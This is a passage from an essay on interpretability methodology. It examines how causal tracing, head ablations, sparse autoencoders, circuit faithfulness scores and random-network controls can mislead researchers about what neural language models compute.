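Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so the two papers disagree less than it seems. The error was to treat tracing and editing as if they answered the same question, first by using tracing to choose the layer to edit and then by using the edit to confirm the tracing. The researchers could read and set every quantity in the model, so the error was conceptual.

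### What later work has found

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that suggests edits override facts more than they replace them. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores at each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The word "South", for South Africa, did not rank first until layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one.

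Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer depends on the prompt's wording. For three prompts with the answer "Paris", tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layers 16, 12 and 20. These few prompts were chosen by hand to demonstrate a software tool, but the results count against the idea that each fact is stored in one place.

The best layer for editing seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer to find its best layer, then compared the results with using one fixed layer for a whole dataset. In GPT-2 XL, on the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, the fixed layer scored 0.987 and the best layers for individual facts scored 1.000. The gap was wider on the WikiBio dataset, at 0.826 against 0.890, but the layer identified by tracing scored only 0.689.

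The original tracing result has held up better than its use as a guide to editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing still pointed mainly to early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, as it did in comparable left-to-right models. The best layers to edit overlapped with these but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

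Even a well-placed edit worked much less reliably in these models when the new answer was several tokens long. The edit was computed for a blank answer, so it didn't account for the half-finished answer that remained once the model had filled in one token of "Inter Miami". Including half-finished answers when computing the edit solved much of the problem. Whether a model "has" the new fact therefore depends on how it produces answers as well as on what one layer contains.

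The location also varies with the model and the kind of knowledge. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that in models based on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recalling facts than the MLP layers do. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while particular instances had theirs in layers 13 to 15. "Knowing a rule" may therefore be another description that covers more than one thing.

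Some researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, traces each of its models and edits the six neighboring layers with the largest total effect. This may work well enough, since edits can succeed at many layers, but it does not show that the edited layers stored the facts.

### Which attention heads learn from examples?

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changes to its weights. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model may continue with "Cairo". Researchers have attributed this ability to two kinds of attention head.

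An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. An earlier head has stored, at each position, which token came just before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley", which followed the first "Mrs", and raises the logit for that word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by this copying, then argues that they play a major role in in-context learning in general, including in large models.

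Part of the evidence was that induction heads appear during training at about the time in-context learning improves, and that removing them from small models makes it worse. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text when it has more text to go on:

token-loss difference = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token)

A function-vector head instead carries a summary of the task. To find such heads for a task like naming antonyms, researchers average each head's output over many antonym prompts. They then take a prompt, shuffle the answers in its examples so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with its average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. Adding the combined outputs of the best heads to a prompt with no examples can make the model name antonyms. *Function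 Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of these heads copy like induction heads, but others do not when tested on repeated random tokens.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed selected heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, giving the model ten examples in each prompt. Removing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing the top induction heads, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, which seemed to support the earlier view.

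The harm from removing induction heads came mostly from heads that also act as function-vector heads. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both scores, but heads near the top on one score usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment and spared the top function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a great deal of harm.

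On the original measure, token-loss difference, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think most of the disagreement with earlier work comes from the choice of measure, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and the small size of the models used in that work. In their own smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

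Both groups of researchers called what they measured "in-context learning", but one group meant that a model predicts text better after reading more of it, and the other meant that a model can work out a task from examples. Copying helps with the first because names and phrases recur. Researchers who measured the first could have recorded every activation in every head without noticing the second.

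### A test that changes the training

Ablation cannot show whether a model needed to learn copying first. Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning to copy helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

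Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by changing the training. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. This model's accuracy at copying repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not have this effect over the first 5,000 training steps.

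On 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt, the model with less copying scored 19.5 percent on average and the ordinary model 20.6 percent. When Şahin and colleagues excluded cases where the right answer appeared in the prompt by chance because another example shared it, the model with less copying did better, with 22.1 percent against 15.1. Yet its token-loss difference appeared to get worse during training, so someone who relied on that measure would have concluded that in-context learning was failing.

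Function-vector heads still developed in this model, which weakens the idea that they require strong induction heads first. It doesn't refute that idea, because some copying survived. One head still scored above 80 percent on the attention pattern typical of induction heads, compared with twelve in the ordinary model. The main comparison also rests on one training run of each model, though further runs showed similar trends.

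The category "function-vector head" may need dividing too. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate heads in three small Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples. Some heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In one model, removing the supporting heads lowered the right answer's log-probability advantage over the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, so an experimenter who removed all the heads together would have concluded that they did nothing.

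Removing only the suppressors raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But "suppressor" describes what a head does in a particular task. One group of heads suppressed correct answers on one of the rules but supported them when the task was to name antonyms. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) divides the ability differently, into recognizing a task and learning it, and looks for separate heads for each.

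### The function as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to describe what they want to explain precisely enough to determine what kind of organization an explanation must capture. They also recommend revisiting the original choice of unit after seeing the results. In their account, neuroscientists made progress on how the brain recognizes objects by dividing the question into narrower ones, such as what a population of neurons represents and how later neurons read it out. Williams and colleagues suggest mapping how a model behaves in unusual cases and where its performance breaks down, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

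It is sensible to treat the description of a behavior as a hypothesis because it makes predictions, though neither paper quite says this. If in-context learning is a single capacity, different measures of it should rise and fall together when researchers ablate heads or change the training. If a fact has one location, tracing and editing should both identify it. Both predictions failed, and the failures suggested better descriptions, which distinguish between copying from a prompt and inferring a task from it, and between supplying an answer and being able to override one. Agreement between the measures would have been less informative, since two measures can share the same flaw.

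Someone who wants to change a model's answer needs a different description of the function than someone who wants to know where the answer came from. Each must show that the other's result applies to their own question before using it.

The best argument for access is that it makes experiments easier to run, so researchers can discover sooner that a category is wrong. To separate the senses that rats used in Lashley's mazes, researchers had to blind, train and operate on the animals, and they argued about his results for decades. Hase and colleagues made thousands of edits to the same model and published their challenge to Meng and colleagues' paper a year after it appeared. Yin and Steinhardt could remove either kind of head from each of 12 models and score both versions of in-context learning. They could also leave in place the heads that did both jobs, whereas Lashley could not remove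 the visual cortex's role in seeing without also removing whatever else it does.

I think this argument is right about speed, but it doesn't show that access supplies the better category. The models didn't change between the earlier and later papers on in-context learning. Researchers could have compared the two measures in 2022, but the comparison became useful only once somebody suspected that they measured different things. Quick experiments can also strengthen a bad category by producing more results that fit it. A thousand traces that peak in the middle layers look like strong support for a storage site. A thousand more would look stronger, but they wouldn't test whether those layers store anything in the sense that someone editing the model needs.

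Researchers also sometimes keep using a category after others have shown its problems. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tests whether induction heads cause in-context learning by ablating the strongest one in each of several small models and scoring how well the model completes copied sequences. The effect was significant in three models and weak or absent in the GPT-2 models. Because the score measures copying, the result provides little evidence about whether these heads help a model infer a task from examples. Running the same ablations on prompts like the one about capitals, where the answer doesn't appear in the examples, would test that directly.

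## What errors remain when experiments are cheap and the specimen never changes?

Paul Broca based his 1861 claim about speech mainly on two men, Leborgne and Lelong, who had each lost all but a few words. The two men had different brains and different injuries, and Broca could not repeat either case. He also kept both brains whole, so he saw the damage only from outside. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned the preserved brains and found that the damage in both reached deep below the surface, into fibers that connect distant regions. Broca may therefore have attributed to one patch of cortex a function that depends on several areas and their connections.

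This was an access error, which is unlikely with a neural network because everyone can study the same one. Lindsay adds that a neuroscientist can blame a puzzling result on an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state, but someone with perfect records of a network doesn't have these excuses and has to admit that the analysis failed.

Repeating an experiment exactly shows only that the result holds for that network, with those inputs and that method. When each experiment takes little effort, researchers can also easily run so many that some succeed by luck.

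### Other networks

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so two networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds end up with different weights. The most direct way to test whether a localization holds generally is to train several networks that differ only in their seeds and look for it in each.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) did this with four language models. Maps of how kinds of token relate to the models' attention heads had much the same overall shape in all four, including a separate outgrowth for spacing tokens. But the researchers studied only one model closely, and they don't know what caused the differences among the others. Researchers who can't afford to train their own copies can use the nine versions of Pythia-14M that its developers released, each trained with a different seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025)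 uses them to examine whether heads that help interpret ambiguous words develop at similar times and in similar places.

There is more evidence on whether a circuit lasts as a network trains and whether it recurs in networks of other sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using snapshots the developers had saved during training. For each snapshot and each of four simple tasks, the team scored every connection and looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

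Individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", stopped doing so late in training, just as a third head began. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Someone who examined the model at 20 billion tokens could have correctly labeled the first head a name mover, but that label would be wrong for the finished model.

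The algorithm was more stable than the heads. In the indirect-object task, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit depended on the heads they had assigned to it:

importance = (effect of ablating the assigned heads) ÷ (effect of ablating all heads that could influence the same step)

After the circuit had formed, this ratio was generally above 50 percent at every stage tested in every model with at least 160 million parameters. For the heads that finally copy the right name or suppress the wrong one, it was generally above 70 percent.

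This is good evidence that a conclusion about an algorithm can remain true after a conclusion about its location stops being true, but it covers one task in one family of models, all trained on the same data. Whether the algorithm counts as the same also depends on how much detail the description includes. The smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition. Heads that suppress repeated names helped the Pythia models choose the right name but made the right name less likely in the original GPT-2 Small circuit. Tigges and colleagues did not compare seeds, and they expect that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms.

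### Repeating the measurement

Researchers also use "seed" for random choices in their own tools, which can vary while the network stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with a list of 16,384 directions. The autoencoders differed only in their seeds. For each direction in one of them, the team calculated

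reappearance rate = (number of other autoencoders with a matching direction) ÷ 95

Two directions matched if they overlapped by at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The average match rate was about 0.75. Many directions appeared in almost every autoencoder, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

Removing the unstable directions harmed the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations much less than removing the stable ones. The unstable directions were active on only about 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, but the result held even when the team removed four times as many to allow for this difference. The unstable directions also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88 percent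 accuracy from written descriptions alone.

A researcher who trains only one autoencoder can't tell which of its features would reappear in another trained on the same network. To address this, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several autoencoders and built a new one from those that recurred most. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. But all 96 autoencoders were trained on activations from the same network, so the recurrence of features across them does not show that a separately trained GPT-2 would have the same features.

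Circuits vary in a similar way. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, for the components that detect repeated segments, using five seeds for each model. It kept components that appeared in at least four of the five resulting circuits.

| Component | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads kept, out of all found | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
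| Neurons kept, out of all found | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

A single search would therefore identify the heads fairly reliably but the neurons poorly. Some of the neurons may be real contributors that matter only for particular examples, as the paper suggests, but one search isn't enough to tell these from artifacts of the method.

### Other inputs

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to have a simple meaning in one collection of sentences that did not hold up in others. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons.

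Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for recipes, 2 for contracts and 0 for everything else. In a collection of web pages with many recipes, the examples that activate it most are all recipes. In a collection of government documents that includes contracts but no recipes, they are all contracts. One researcher will therefore report a recipe neuron and another a contract neuron, and each label will fit every top example that researcher sees. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* attributes the problem partly to how BERT's activations are arranged and partly to common text collections covering only a narrow range of possible sentences. It recommends using several datasets.

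Later researchers have checked whether circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for connections between features in Gemma-2-2B that contribute to toxic text and to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It repeated each search with a new sample of examples and measured the overlap:

overlap = (connections found in both searches) ÷ (connections found in either)

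The overlap was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. If both sycophancy circuits had 100 connections, an overlap of 0.58 would mean that they shared about 73. Yet when *CircuitSteer* combined each circuit's features into a single direction for steering the model, the two sycophancy directions were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.97. Averaging many features makes the steering direction insensitive to exactly which connections the search found. The direction is therefore reliable, but that is not evidence that the circuit diagram is right in detail.

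Not every circuit varies this much. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits that represent whether something is alive, using three seeds and different subsets of sentences, and the overlap was between 0.8 and 1. Stability needs to be measured for each circuit, and drawing a new sample of sentences is easy.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals were significantly related to the task.

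A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If each of 50,000 voxels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass even in a brain where nothing is happening. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false result by the number of tests. To keep the risk for the whole scan below 5 percent, each of the 50,000 voxels must pass a test with a false-positive rate of one in a million.

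Perfect measurements would have prevented the salmon study's false positives, because a dead brain has no activity to correlate with anything. Measurements of a network have no noise, but its activity can still correlate with a property by chance, depending on which inputs the researcher chooses. A researcher who tests GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads for a link with some property of a few hundred sentences should expect about seven to pass at the usual 5 percent level, even if none is related to that property.

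In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Several patterns in its activations correlated weakly with whether a review was positive, but the researchers don't expect these correlations to survive a correction for the number of tests. A probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than guessing. This is a harder problem because the result may not be a statistical accident. Even random weights give each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in positive reviews.

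The probe's success therefore needs a different comparison. Instead of asking whether a trained network beats guessing, a researcher can ask whether it beats the same architecture with random weights. Méloux and colleagues train the same kind of probe on *B* randomized networks and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 randomized networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

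The comparison covered three kinds of information, with 100 randomized networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third kind was the locations of places, which earlier research had predicted from language models' internals and presented as evidence that they build a model of the world. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings of place names explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while trained layers raised it slightly and ended clearly above the random ones.

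So a weaker version of the claim about geography still holds: the model's layers do add something, but much of what the probe finds was already in the embeddings. BERT may still have information about sentiment and grammar, but the other results show that a probe's success in a given layer is poor evidence that the layer computed the information.

### Features of untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders can mislead researchers in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. As another control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

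A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then used the explanation to judge which of the tokens marked in new examples really activated the feature. In the largest model, the features of trained and randomized networks scored similarly, while those of the control scored close to chance. An autoencoder can thus find easily explained features in a network that has learned nothing, as long as the same word always enters the network as the same vector.

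In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the randomized models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score for explanations does not show that an autoencoder has learned anything from a trained model. The gap between trained and randomized models was also clearer in smaller models. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

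Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. In some versions they fixed its directions at random values. In another they let each direction move, but required it to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On activations from real language models, these restricted autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on three common tests:

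| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 with the starting direction is a loose restriction. A direction that satisfies it can still overlap by 0.6 with any feature at right angles to the starting direction, whereas two random directions in a space this large overlap by only about 0.02. The version that could move may therefore have learned a good deal. But the scores don't distinguish directions that represent a feature closely from directions that only partly align with it.

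Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, which they made by combining 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time, into vectors of 100 numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the vectors but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features, so an autoencoder can describe activations well and still miss most of what produced them.

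These results mean that reproducibility alone cannot show that a network learned a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features are unlikely to be accidents of one autoencoder's seed, but autoencoders trained on a random network might also agree with one another, because they would all find the same consistent words. Researchers therefore need to compare features both across seeds and with those from a random network.

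### The score depends on the test

Circuits usually come with a faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the whole model's behavior when researchers ablate everything else. For the task of identifying an indirect object, the score is

faithfulness = (margin of the right name over the wrong one in the circuit) ÷ (the same margin in the full model) × 100

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices behind a circuit's faithfulness score. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what values to substitute, and which token positions to ablate. They also choose whether to destroy a normal signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. The options the paper gives for each choice multiply to 384 combinations,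 though some would be impractical. No two of the seven well-known studies it compares made all the same choices.

A circuit's score can depend on whether the test ablates components or connections, as a made-up example shows. Component *A* adds 2 to the margin, and component *B* adds 1, but only if it receives *A*'s output. A researcher reports a circuit that contains both components and their connections to the output, but overlooks the connection from *A* to *B*. If the test ablates only components outside the circuit, *B* still receives *A*'s output, so the margin is 3 and the circuit scores 100 percent. Ablating every connection outside the circuit also removes the one from *A* to *B*, so *B* adds nothing, the margin is 2, and the score falls to 67 percent.

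This difference occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues described their indirect-object circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that scores for this circuit and others were highly sensitive to such choices, and concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. In the made-up example, the stricter test is more useful because it exposes the missing connection. But a researcher who tried both tests and reported only the higher score would be repeating the salmon error with analyses in place of voxels. Brain imaging has this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study in which research groups reached different results when they used the same data to answer the same question.

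### Cheap remedies

Complete access makes many of the necessary controls easy. Randomizing a network's weights takes a few lines of code, whereas nobody can produce a living brain with the same anatomy but random connections. Méloux and colleagues point out that 20 randomized networks are enough to reach a *p* below 0.05, and that some controls need at most one additional run of the model.

A control has to remove whatever the claim is about. Randomly rotating a layer's activations scrambles the individual neurons but preserves everything a linear probe could read, so it can test whether single neurons are special, but not whether training put some information in the layer.

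Controls can also mislead if researchers run them only once. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared ablating selected heads with ablating randomly chosen heads, originally using one random choice per condition. It then repeated a control with eight more random choices in two models. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point of each other, so one choice had been enough. In Pythia 1B, the control had produced a large effect, but the repeats showed that this depended mainly on which heads were chosen. The paper recommends at least five random choices whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

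Repeated training is the remedy that needs the most compute. It is practical for small networks and autoencoders, but few groups could train a large language model even twice to see whether a circuit recurs. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because it would have needed too much compute, even though those models were already trained.

It is harder to say how often published work uses these controls. Even careful studies often rely on a single run for their main results. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, used one seed for most of their comparisons and three for a smaller set. Estimating the rate would require checking a representative sample of papers for each control.

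Méloux and colleagues recommend borrowing several practices from other fields, including preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration may work less well for neural networks because experiments are so quick to run. A medical researcher can't secretly run a large trial before predicting its result, but someone with a network's weights can run the experiment in minutes, see the result, and then register the prediction. Inputs set aside for a final test have a similar weakness, because they become less of a test each time a researcher adjusts the method after looking at the result. A prediction about a network that nobody has trained yet would be more convincing, because the researcher could not have checked the answer.
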